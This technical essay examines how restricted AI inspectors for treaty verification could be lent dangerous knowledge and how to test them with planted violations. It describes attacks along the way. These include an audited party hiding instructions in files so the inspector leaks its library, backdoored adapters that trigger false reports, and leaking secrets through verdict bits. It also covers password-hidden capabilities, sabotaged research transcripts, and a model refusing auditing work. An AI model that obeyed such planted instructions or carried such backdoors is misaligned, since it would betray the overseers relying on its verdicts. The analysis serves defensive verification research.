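Detectors and answer keys give a restricted inspector only what experts thought to prepare. Its operators could instead lend it the missing knowledge, then remove it when the inspection ends. Related experiments suggest this could work. Models trained on filtered data can use facts from a document they are given, and developers can confine knowledge of a subject to one part of a model and switch that part on or off. However, nobody appears to have tried either method with an inspector, and while the inspector has the knowledge, stealing it would be as dangerous as stealing one that was never restricted.

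### An open-book inspection

The simplest loan is a library, and it would work like this:

1. The parties place the restricted inspector in a sealed facility with the audited system, its records, and a set of reference documents on the restricted subject.
2. When the inspector meets a suspicious item, it looks up the relevant documents and reads them alongside the item.
3. It releases only its verdict.
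4. The operators wipe its working memory and remove the library.

This procedure doesn't change the inspector's weights, so the last step doesn't depend on unlearning. If anyone suspects the weights did change, the operators can delete the copy and reload the original.

O'Brien and colleagues tested something close to the second step on their filtered models, trained without text on dangerous biology. They took 1,000 abstracts from the kind of papers their filter removes and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory and others would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. In the closed-book version, the model being tested got only the question. In the open-book version, it also got the abstract.

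Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well on the open-book version. When the models had no reference text and the answer options were hidden, the strongest filter lowered the score on the WMDP biology questions from 36.3% to 24.4%. So a model that lacks a fact can still use it when someone supplies it.

But this experiment tested reading comprehension, because every abstract contained the answer to its question. An inspector would rarely have a text that did. Suppose the library has a page on protamine that describes it as a treatment for heparin overdose. To catch the error in the alarming warfarin reply, the inspector would have to find that page, notice that it never mentions warfarin, and conclude that the advice is wrong. The models in the experiment were small and had not been trained as chatbots, so a frontier model would surely read better. But nobody has measured whether it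 could make that kind of judgement about a subject it had never studied.

Finding the right page could be the harder part. O'Brien and colleagues' token count implies that WMDP's 24,453 biology papers average about 6,200 tokens each, so a model that could read a million tokens at once could fit only about 160 of them. The inspector would therefore have to search the library, and it would need to know roughly what to search for. Experts could help by writing a short guide to the subject for the inspector to read first.

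How developers filter the training data may also affect how well an inspector reads the library. The loss masking that Rathi and Radford tested lets a model read forbidden words, so it may still learn something about them. That would probably help an open-book inspector more than token removal would, since a model that saw only blanks in training might struggle with a document full of the missing words. But that knowledge would also make the inspector less safe to share.

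A criminal could exploit a model's ability to use text it is given, so O'Brien and colleagues also tried to remove that ability. They added circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on forbidden text. Models with this protection resisted answering the biology questions even when the abstract contained the answer. An inspector with the same protection would be unable to use its reference texts. Someone who stole the model would be hindered less, because none of the defences held when the researchers combined further training with the open-book test. The developers of an open-book inspector should therefore probably leave circuit breaking out.

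Lending the inspector dangerous documents would give up little of the safety gained by removing its knowledge. Anyone who stole the inspector without the documents would still need to find them, and O'Brien and colleagues note that a model adds little when people could search the same sources themselves. They also suggest that companies could lend knowledge to filtered models by giving only trusted users access to databases of dual-use knowledge.

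The library is ordinary text, so anyone who breaks in can easily read it. The inspector's questions are a less obvious leak. If the inspector interviews the audited system, its questions go to a model that the other side owns, and a well-informed question can reveal the important detail. For example, asking whether the clotting test should come before the tooth extraction reveals that there is a test and that its timing is important. The operators would therefore have to wipe the audited copy and its logs as well. An audited party could also hide instructions in its files telling the inspector to quote the library in its next question, so the operators would need to keep the interview channel closed to the outside until the inspection ends.

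### A removable module

A library supplies facts, but may not supply the practised understanding an inspector needs to follow up on a half-right answer. Developers could store that understanding in a removable part of the model, using a technique from *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024). In ordinary training, every passage of text produces a gradient, a list of small changes to the weights that would improve the model's predictions. All the weights can change, so knowledge of a subject spreads through the whole model. Gradient routing blocks some of the changes, depending on what the passage is about.

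Cloud and colleagues remove a subject from a model by adding extra neurons, routing what the model learns about that subject towards them during training, and then deleting them. A developer who wanted to lend the knowledge would store the extra neurons securely instead of deleting them.

Gradient routing has an advantage over the seemingly simpler method of filtering out the restricted text and training a separate part on it later. Filters miss some of the text, and gradient routing partly makes up for this through an effect called absorption. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single position in a model's activations. Related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with that position too, although nobody had routed them. Once part of a model specializes in a subject, unlabelled text on the same subject tends to change that part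 most.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how much knowledge still leaks into the rest of the model in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, intending to remove the Spanish, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. After they deleted the Spanish part of the model, it knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, although it had read 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. In effect, less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the model, whereas all of it would have with filtering.

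The same researchers then removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer for biology, and deleted them after training. To test the removal, they trained the model on biology again until it predicted biology articles as well as an ordinary model. This took 92 million tokens of biology, as many as a model trained with strict filtering needed. A model treated with RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations, needed only 13 million. Reserving part of the model for biology took about 5% to 6% more computing power to reach the same general ability.

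One training run therefore produces both an informed model and a restricted one, and Shilov and colleagues suggest giving them to different users. They also expect the restricted model to be able to use dangerous text supplied in its context, so a developer could combine a module with a library of such text.

### Attaching and detaching

An inspector would need several modules if the parties restricted several subjects. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add one small module per subject to each layer of a model. The layer then computes

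output = E₁(h) + m₂·E₂(h) + … + m_N·E_N(h)

where h is the input, E₁ is the core that always runs, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is 1 if the module is attached and 0 if it is not. During training, text on a restricted subject always changes its own module, and changes the core only part of the time. The developers sometimes switch on a random module for ordinary text too, so that the core learns to work with or without company.

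Roland and colleagues report results as a compute ratio, the share of an ordinary model's training compute needed to predict the same text equally well. A ratio of 1 means the model predicts as well as the ordinary one. In a first experiment on children's stories, they treated four topics as restricted. The topics averaged 0.95 with their modules attached, compared with 0.96 for separate models trained on filtered data. One topic fell to 0.61 with its module detached, compared with 0.65 for filtering.

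A model can reach a ratio of 0.61 while knowing little about the removed topic, because much of what helps it predict a story about one topic is general English, which it learns from all the other stories. Roland and colleagues found that the ratio for removed subjects fell as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, probably because larger models owe more of their performance to specialist knowledge. The trend is less certain for the largest models, because they trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes and the result for restoring virology at 5 billion parameters was out of line with the others.

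They also tried real subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and the programming language Lisp as a stand-in for a company's private code. An 800-million-parameter model with four modules came close to matching five separately filtered models, with a fifth of the training. When the researchers gradually increased a module's contribution from 0 to 1, performance on its subject returned to the level of an ordinary model and performance on other text stayed the same. The modules also worked together, although the researchers had never trained the model with all of them attached. Four modules that work in any combination give 2⁴ = 16 inspectors, so the parties could lend only the subject that a particular inspection required.

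Modules had their largest advantage over filtering when labels were missing. With half the training data unlabelled, the compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60 for modules and 0.85 for filtering. This matters for a treaty because the two sides would probably not agree on a label for every document.

These results all measure how well a model predicts text, not whether an inspector with a module attached could tell a dangerous plan from a flawed one. An inspector would also need a lot more training to follow instructions and conduct interviews, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether that training would strengthen or weaken the separation. Their test of deliberate relearning was also mild, using about half a million tokens per subject. They concede that no method can cleanly separate a dangerous subject from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

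Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, divide knowledge much more finely, by document. They trained a billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. In each layer, 500 neurons are always active, and each article also uses its own random selection of 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000 others. Switching off an article's selection removed most of the facts found only in that article but kept facts that also appeared elsewhere. The effect was much like that of retraining the model without the article.

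With such a model, the parties could lend the contents of a single report instead of a whole subject. But facts that appear in several articles remain in the shared neurons. This is useful in copyright disputes but a problem for weapons knowledge, because if three papers describe the same dangerous step, switching off one, or perhaps even all three, may not remove it. The developers would have to treat all the papers on the subject as one source. Ghosal and colleagues did something similar with the Harry Potter books, and their removal withstood a relearning attack that reversed ordinary unlearning in fewer than ten training steps.

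### Who brings the module

The clear advantage of a module over a library, an answer key or a detector is that it could give the inspector a working grasp of the subject, including the ability to reason about dangers that the experts never listed. That also makes a stolen module more dangerous. Each module in the 800-million-parameter model had 49.2 million parameters, or about 98 megabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which an ordinary gigabit connection could carry in under a second. If the core of the inspector is already public, a thief who copies the module has the complete informed model.

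Somebody in the joint project must handle the dangerous text if the core and the modules are trained together. The parties could avoid this with adapters, which are small sets of weights trained on top of a finished model. One side would take the shared inspector home, train an adapter on its secret documents, and bring the adapter to the inspection. Roland and colleagues found that single adapters performed about as well as modules, but interfered with each other when several were active.

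The technique is being applied to larger models. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) routes unwanted behaviour into adapters on finished models of up to 32 billion parameters, whereas earlier work stopped at 5 billion. The method is meant to remove behaviour that a model picks up in training, so the paper is only indirect evidence about lending knowledge.

The audited side, however, will want to know that a secret adapter has no backdoor that makes the inspector report violations that never happened, and the side that trained it won't want anyone to look inside. The two sides could run the inspector with and without the adapter on a set of harmless cases and compare the verdicts. That would expose a crude backdoor, but probably not one triggered by a particular phrase. A library is easier to check, because a few cleared experts from both sides could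 read it.

### A pair of models

The dangerous knowledge could also stay in a separate model. A general inspector without that knowledge would read everything, pass suspicious items to a fully informed specialist, and receive a short verdict on each. The specialist would never leave its facility, so nobody would need to add knowledge to the inspector or remove it afterward. No one seems to have tested such a pair, but it is possible to work out how much could leak.

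Suppose the restricted inspector reads a million documents and passes on the 1,000 most suspicious, and the specialist answers yes or no to each. The amount of information that leaves the facility depends on what the parties agree to release:

| Released result | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer | 1,000 × log₂ 2 | 1,000 |
| Which ten documents are the worst | log₂ of the number of ways to pick 10 from 1,000 | about 78 |
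| The number of yes answers | log₂ 1,001 | about 10 |
| Whether that number exceeds an agreed limit | log₂ 2 | 1 |

A thousand bits is 125 characters of text, or almost four 256-bit cryptographic keys. That is tiny compared with a model's weights, but someone who has tampered with the specialist could use it to send a sentence. A single bit is much safer, though it may not settle an accusation, because the accused party will ask which document proves the violation. The list of ten documents looks like a reasonable compromise.

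The audited party could also use the verdicts to learn from the specialist, since it supplies the documents. Suppose the secret is the correct dose of a medicine, out of 1,024 possible doses. The party could plant ten documents, each claiming that the dose lies in a different half of the possibilities. If the specialist flags every document whose claim is true, the ten verdicts identify the dose, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. With 1,000 verdicts, the party could learn 100 such secrets. If it saw only one bit per inspection, it would need at least ten inspections to learn one. The parties should therefore keep the separate verdicts inside the facility, even though each is only one bit.

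The specialist has to receive the suspicious documents before it can return verdicts, so its location matters. If it is in the country that supplied its knowledge, the documents have to go there, and they are probably the ones the audited party most wants to protect. If it is with the audited party, the supplier has to trust the security of the other side's building. A facility that both sides guard would avoid sending the documents abroad, but then the parties may wonder why the specialist doesn't read everything itself.

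That would often be the better choice, because the specialist can judge only the documents it receives. If the restricted inspector passes on 90% of dangerous documents and the specialist recognizes 95% of those, the pair catches 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86%. If the restricted inspector can't tell that the dangerous documents are suspicious, the pair catches none. The restricted inspector could also send a random sample of the documents it doesn't find suspicious, but this helps only if violations are common. If one document in 100,000 is dangerous, a sample of 300 has about a 0.3% chance of including one.

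Pairing a restricted inspector with a specialist makes more sense when there are many sites. Copies of the inspector could work in dozens of data centres while one specialist stayed in the most secure place available. This arrangement also limits how much hostile text reaches the specialist, so an audited party would have fewer chances to find an input that fools it.

### Keeping the knowledge and restricting access

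A fourth arrangement removes nothing and controls who may use the knowledge. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, makes the case for ordinary AI services. A question about how antibodies recognize a virus may come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack, and its wording doesn't reveal which. A determined attacker can also split one plainly harmful question into many innocent ones. Wybitul therefore wants the service to check who is asking:

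1. Experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories by risk.
2. For each category, the company decides what proof a user must show, such as an identity check or a biosafety certificate.
3. While the model writes an answer, the system works out which category the answer belongs to.
4. If the user lacks the right proof, the system refuses or steps up its monitoring.

The burden on ordinary users could be small. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system requiring proof for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, and that a basic identity check costs less than $2 per user.

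Sorting the answers is the hard part, because a small classifier monitoring a large model may not be able to interpret everything the large model can, and attackers can exploit the difference. Wybitul proposes monitoring the model's own expert modules instead. If virology knowledge is stored in one module, using that knowledge activates the module, and the system can then check the user's permission. An attacker who kept the module inactive to avoid detection would also lose access to the knowledge. This was only a proposal in 2025, but the modules Roland and colleagues built are a step towards it.

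AI companies do something similar on a large scale. In 2026, Anthropic offers one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards, and OpenAI gives vetted users access with fewer restrictions through its Daybreak program. This suggests that companies would rather control access to a capable model than maintain one whose dangerous knowledge has been removed.

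The example doesn't apply well to an inspector shared by rivals. A company keeps the weights on its own computers, so it can refuse a request, keep a record of it and close an account. But two states that share an inspector both want to examine the weights, and whoever holds a copy can ignore the access rules. Identity checks don't help much either, because each side already knows who the other's officials are and still distrusts them.

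Access control could still work if neither side held a usable copy of the inspector. The parties could encrypt the full inspector and split the key, so that the inspector ran only when both supplied their halves and only inside hardware they both trusted. The inspector would keep all its knowledge, so its judgement would be as good as its developers could make it. But the protection would depend entirely on the hardware and the key, and one successful break-in would release the full inspector.

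### The same danger for less time

All four arrangements face the objection that they create the informed inspector that the restriction was meant to prevent. If the parties can guard that inspector during an inspection, they could arguably guard it all the time and leave its knowledge in place. If they can't, lending the knowledge undoes the benefit of removing it.

Defenders of lending can reply that it exposes the dangerous knowledge to theft for less time and in fewer places. If twelve countries each keep a fully informed inspector all year, there are 12 × 365 = 4,380 inspector-days on which somebody could steal one. If they keep restricted inspectors instead and lend the knowledge at one facility for four five-day inspections, there are 20, or about 1/219 as many.

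This reply is only half true of the pair of models and of access control. Both confine the danger to one place, but the weights containing the dangerous knowledge exist all year. A library or module also has to be kept somewhere between inspections, though it can go back to the country that supplied it, which already guards such knowledge in its own laboratories.

Even for a library or a module, a factor of 219 overstates the benefit, because thefts do not happen at random times. The audited party knows when the inspection will happen and can prepare for months. Copying a module takes about a second, and no one can recall a stolen copy. Shorter exposure protects well against an opportunist or a careless employee, but less well against the state hosting the inspection.

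Limiting how much data can leave the facility may protect the knowledge better than keeping the inspection short. If only 1,000 bits can leave at each inspection, smuggling out the module's 787 million bits would take 787,000 inspections. This calculation assumes that data can leave only through the official channel, so the parties would have to check the building for hidden wires, radios and storage devices before the module arrived and again before anyone left.

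## How would one test whether a restricted inspector is good enough?

Researchers could test a restricted inspector now by using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They would build two inspectors that differ only in whether they know medicine, hide violations in the systems both inspect, and compare what each catches. An inspector can have a good average catch rate and still miss one kind of violation, so the trial has to measure each kind separately.

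### Building a matched pair

The cleanest way to get the pair is to train two models from scratch on the same data, leaving medicine out for one of them. But the models that most researchers can afford to train from scratch would be poor inspectors even if they knew medicine. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a method that starts from a finished model and moves the hazardous knowledge into "experts", parts of the network that run only on some inputs, so that developers can remove them. Applied to medicine, this method could turn one large open model into both inspectors, though the restricted one might keep more traces of the subject than a model trained without it.

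The same paper argues that developers should compare removal methods on the final model they deliver, so the trial should come after both inspectors have learned to conduct interviews and give verdicts.

The researchers would also have to check that any difference between the inspectors comes from the missing medical knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues worried that their filtered model did badly on biology questions only because it had seen too few multiple-choice tests. They trained both the filtered and unfiltered models on 98,764 more multiple-choice documents, after screening out biology research, and the filtered model still scored well below the other. The restricted inspector might also still know some of the medicine it was meant to lack. Rathi and Radford recall that researchers could draw basic French out of an early language model whose training data had seemingly contained none.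 A direct quiz on medicine would show whether the restricted inspector knows as little as intended.

Testing both inspectors on a second subject they both know, such as car repair, would help show whether the restricted inspector does worse because it lacks medical knowledge or because it is weaker in general. Suppose the informed inspector catches 85% of the medical violations and the restricted one catches 60%, while on car repair they catch 88% and 84%. The restricted inspector is 4 points worse even on a subject it knows, so its missing medical knowledge accounts for about 21 points of the 25-point gap on medicine.

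### Planting the violations

The rule for the trial could be that no AI system may give specialist-level advice on medicines. Each planted violation needs a clean counterpart that resembles it:

| Job | Planted violation | Clean counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Reading records | A log in which the system plans a warfarin patient's tooth extraction correctly | A log in which it explains the leaflet that comes with warfarin |
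| Grading answers | A dull answer that is correct | An alarming answer that is wrong |
| Elicitation | A model that hides specialist knowledge behind a password | A model that never had the knowledge |

Without clean cases, an inspector could get a perfect score by flagging everything. Ghanem and Al-Bander make this point in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) and want auditors to publish their false-alarm rate beside their detection rate.

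The closest existing model for such a trial is probably *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026). One expert carried out ten research projects honestly, then produced twelve sabotaged versions designed to reach a wrong conclusion. Twenty-five people, with AI help, each examined one or more of the 22 records, spending up to 90 minutes on each. They gave a sabotaged record a higher suspicion score than an honest one only 59% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Claude Fable 5.1 managed 73%, although it could not run experiments as they could. None of these auditors had any knowledge removed, so the informed inspector in the medical trial might also do badly, and a small gap between the two inspectors would then be weak evidence that the restricted one is good enough.

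Shenoy and colleagues also told their auditors in advance what did not count as sabotage, such as messy code or a mistake the researcher later corrected. The medical trial would need an equally clear line between ordinary and specialist advice, agreed before anyone saw the results.

Both inspectors would do every job once alone and once with supplied knowledge, which would be an answer key for grading and a reference library or removable module for the other jobs. The informed inspector should get the same help as the restricted one, because a library that raises both scores by the same amount is useful but hasn't made up for the restricted inspector's missing training.

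Experts would prepare these materials for some of the removed subtopics, such as blood thinners and diabetes drugs, but not for others, such as anaesthetics. The researchers would separately score the subtopics without materials, which stand in for dangers that nobody has thought of. These are likely to be hardest for the restricted inspector, since small filtered models already had trouble telling one medical field from another.

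The researchers should also record refusals separately from misses. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) reports using a Claude Sonnet model as its auditor because the safeguards on the stronger Claude Opus 4 made it refuse to engage with material on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Such a refusal lowers the score just as ignorance would, but the remedy is to change the safeguards rather than to give the inspector a library.

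### What false alarms cost

In an invented example, an audited party hands over 1,000,000 records. Of these, 50,000 concern the restricted subject, and 50 of those are violations. An inspector that can only recognize the topic can do no better than flag all 50,000. It catches every violation, but only 50 of its flags (0.1%) are correct.

A second inspector can make distinctions within the topic. It catches 80% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the 49,950 legitimate records on the subject:

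true alarms = 0.80 × 50 = 40

false alarms = 0.01 × 49,950 ≈ 500

share of alarms that are true = 40 / 540 ≈ 7%

The second inspector is practical to use even at seven percent, while the first is not. If a person needs five minutes to check each alarm, the first creates more than 4,000 hours of work and the second creates 45. The first also exposes 49,950 of the audited party's legitimate records to outside reviewers, compared with 500 for the second.

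Scher and Thiergart suggest sending flagged items to a multinational committee whose computers have no outside connection. They consider this check critical because the classifier will make mistakes, but they admit it may be difficult to do without leaking secrets. In this example, an inspector that can only recognize the topic makes that difficulty about a hundred times worse. Recognizing the topic would be enough only if the rule banned the whole subject, since all 50,000 records would then be violations.

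The committee would need people who know the restricted subject and would disagree with the inspector when it was wrong. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that they would disagree. In that study, 71 people tested a shopping assistant with the help of AI agents, and they frequently accepted the agents' judgements with little change. The trial could measure how readily human reviewers accept the inspector's judgements by giving them a mixture of true and false alarms.

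In the example, reducing false alarms improves the inspector more than catching the remaining violations does. If it caught all 50 violations but still flagged 1% of legitimate records, about 9% of its alarms would be true. If it still caught 40 but flagged only 0.1% of legitimate records, about 44% would be true.

The trial should therefore report how much each inspector catches at a fixed, low false-alarm rate. AUC can hide large differences there because it averages over all false-alarm rates. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* tested an AI agent that looked for models with harmful further training. Two versions of the agent, one of which could also run code, had the same AUC of 0.811. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, one version caught 4.2% of the harmful models and the other caught 56.2%.

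### When many misses are tolerable

The arithmetic supports Scher and Thiergart's point that a filter with many misses may be good enough, as long as the misses are independent. An inspector with a 20% chance of catching each violation will catch at least one of 20 with probability

1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 98.8%

A blind spot changes this. Suppose, again as an illustration, that 30% of the types of violation lie in the inspector's blind spot and that it catches 20% of the rest. Its average catch rate is then 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%, but its chance of catching a violator who commits 20 violations depends on how the violator chooses them:

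| How the violator chooses | Chance of at least one catch in 20 |
|---|---|
| A new type at random each time | 1 − 0.86²⁰ ≈ 95% |
| One type drawn at random and kept | 0.7 × (1 − 0.8²⁰) ≈ 69% |
| A type known to lie in the blind spot | 0% |

In the middle case, detection stays below 70% however many violations occur, because 30% of these violators stick to a type that the inspector never detects. This case is probably more realistic than the first, since someone working towards a particular result keeps needing the same kind of help. The last case applies to an audited party that knows what the developers removed.

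An inspector with no blind spot that caught 14% of every type would have the same 14% average. Testers can distinguish it from an inspector with a blind spot only by planting several versions of each type. One catch shows that a type is not wholly in the blind spot, but it takes many misses to suggest that it is. If the inspector has a 20% chance of catching a type, it will miss 14 independent versions in a row only about 4% of the time (0.8¹⁴), so 14 straight misses are fairly good evidence of a blind spot or something close to one.

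In the sabotage trial, the auditors' misses clustered on certain flaws. The saboteur used 33 separate flaws, and the human auditors had 155 opportunities to spot one, an average of 4.7 per flaw. They missed the flaw completely in 74% of those opportunities. If every flaw had been equally hard to spot, about eight of the 33 should have escaped everyone, but 16 did. A few more auditors of the same kind would probably have found some of those 16, but fewer than the average rate suggests.

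### How many cases to plant

If the restricted inspector catches every violation in a trial, the strength of the claim this supports depends on the number of cases. An inspector with a true miss rate of 5% would get through n random cases without a miss with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% for 58 cases and 4.8% for 59. So testers need 59 planted cases without a miss to claim, at 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 5%. With one miss, they would need 93 cases in total.

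Even a good inspector, with a true miss rate of 2%, would get through 59 cases without a miss only about 30% of the time (0.98⁵⁹), so the testers should plan for more cases. The three jobs, each tested on listed and unlisted subtopics, make six groups, and 59 cases in each comes to 354. All the inspectors can work on the same cases. The elicitation cases would take the most work to prepare, because each one needs a model with a hidden ability.

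The same calculation applies to false alarms. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention a verification company that tested its instrument on 60 clean cases and got no false alarms. That is good practice, but it shows only that the false-alarm rate is probably below about 5%. At 5%, an inspector would wrongly flag about 50,000 of the million records above. Claiming a rate below 1% requires 299 clean cases without an alarm, and claiming a rate below 0.1% requires about 3,000. Clean cases are easier to get than dangerous ones, since any hospital or medical publisher has plenty of ordinary text.

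All of these figures hold only if the testers draw their cases at random from the class they want to make claims about. Fifty-nine cases on blood thinners don't support a claim about anaesthetics, and 59 rewordings of three ideas are closer to three cases than to 59. Shenoy and colleagues collected 104 audits, but these covered only ten research projects, and the 95% interval around their AUC of 0.59 runs from 0.37 to 0.77. Adding projects would have narrowed that interval more than adding auditors.

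One researcher wrote all of the sabotaged records, and the team cautions that its counts apply only to those records, not to research sabotage in general. The auditors identified fewer of the flaws when the team looked only at projects that the saboteur would have chosen to attack. Planted cases spread evenly across subtopics may likewise overstate an inspector's ability, because a real violator would choose subtopics to its own advantage.

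For this reason, a list of the kinds of cases the testers planted is as important as the score. The four industry practitioners whom Park and colleagues interviewed similarly asked to see what an audit using AI had covered, and they thought the auditing agents themselves needed regular evaluation.

### Would a second inspector help?

A second inspector from a different developer would catch some of what the first one missed, but it would probably not cover a gap that both developers had created on purpose. Ghanem and Al-Bander offer a simple model of this, which they borrow from reliability engineering. Let γ be the chance that a shared cause makes every inspector miss a violation, and let q be the chance that one inspector misses it for reasons of its own. The chance that k inspectors all miss it is

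γ + (1 − γ)·qᵏ

Adding inspectors shrinks the second term towards zero but does not change γ. In the earlier illustrative example, a 30% blind spot gives γ = 0.3, and a 20% catch rate outside it gives q = 0.8. One inspector then misses a random violation 86% of the time and ten miss it about 38% of the time, but the miss rate stays above 30% however many inspectors are added.

The paper's shared causes are parts that two AI systems have in common, such as the base model, training data or tools. Inspectors from companies in two different countries might share very few of these, but if both companies removed knowledge of the same list of subjects, that list is also a shared cause. Ghanem and Al-Bander point to a similar problem with ordinary checking software, where an error in the specification can affect both the checker and the system it checks without appearing in any inventory of parts.

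Even without a deliberate gap, models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. The paper cites a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent ones. If any two of n judges have correlated misses, with correlation ρ, the number of independent judges they are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

and nine judges come to two when ρ is about 0.44. If each judge missed 10% of cases, this correlation would be consistent with a γ of up to 4.6%. It would also be consistent with a γ of zero, because some cases may simply be harder than others for everyone. The two explanations predict nearly the same results for one or two judges. For nine judges, they predict that 4.6% or 0.9% of cases escape them all. The medical trial should therefore run at least three restricted inspectors on the same cases, and preferably more. These percentages come from the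 model and its assumed miss rate. Nobody has measured γ for AI auditors.

The sabotage trial suggests that a different kind of auditor can catch flaws that others miss. The model GPT-5.6 Sol fully identified two flaws that no human auditor had spotted even in part. Combining the best findings from two human audits of the same record also raised the average identification score from 21.9% to 33.9%. But that calculation assumes someone can tell which findings are correct, and people without the restricted knowledge may be unable to.

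The parties could also build two inspectors with different gaps, each covering the subject the other lacked. In the shared-fault model this would lower γ, perhaps to almost nothing. But together the two inspectors would hold all the knowledge that the restriction was meant to remove, so a thief could get it by stealing both.

### Who may write the planted cases

For the medical trial, doctors and pharmacists can write the cases, and the researchers can publish them afterwards. A trial on a real weapons subject is harder, because a convincing violation contains some of the knowledge that the inspector must not have. Someone without that knowledge could write only cases that look dangerous, and an inspector might catch all of those but miss technically correct violations that look ordinary.

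Whoever writes the cases can also bias the result. The inspector's developers would tend to plant violations they had already thought of. A state that expected to be inspected would have a reason to plant easy ones, so that a weak inspector passed. It is probably best for cleared specialists from each side to write cases separately, inside the sealed facility, and for the testers to report the results for each side's cases separately. If an inspector does much better on one side's cases, the other side has probably thought of something that the first side missed or does not want to reveal. Even so, a state's planted cases would reveal information to its rival, as would its list of knowledge to remove.

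*Evaluation without Generation* (2026) describes a way to detect image models that someone has adapted to produce child sexual abuse material. The law prevents testers from generating samples, so the method classifies a model from its weights and internal responses instead. The paper suggests that this could complement ordinary tests in areas such as bioweapons. It might reduce the number of dangerous answers that anyone has to write or read in the elicitation part of a trial. But the work covers only one kind of adaptation, the paper also demonstrates an attack that rescales the weights, and the method could not supply planted records for an inspector to read.

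An easier plan would be to run the full trial on medicine and then confirm the result with a small number of real cases. This works only if removing medicine affects the inspector in much the same way as removing a weapons subject. Medicine's distinctive vocabulary may make it unusually easy to recognize. The researchers could repeat the trial with a harmless subject that people discuss in everyday words, such as negotiation. If the restricted inspector did much worse there, the medical result would be a poor guide to subjects such as computer security.
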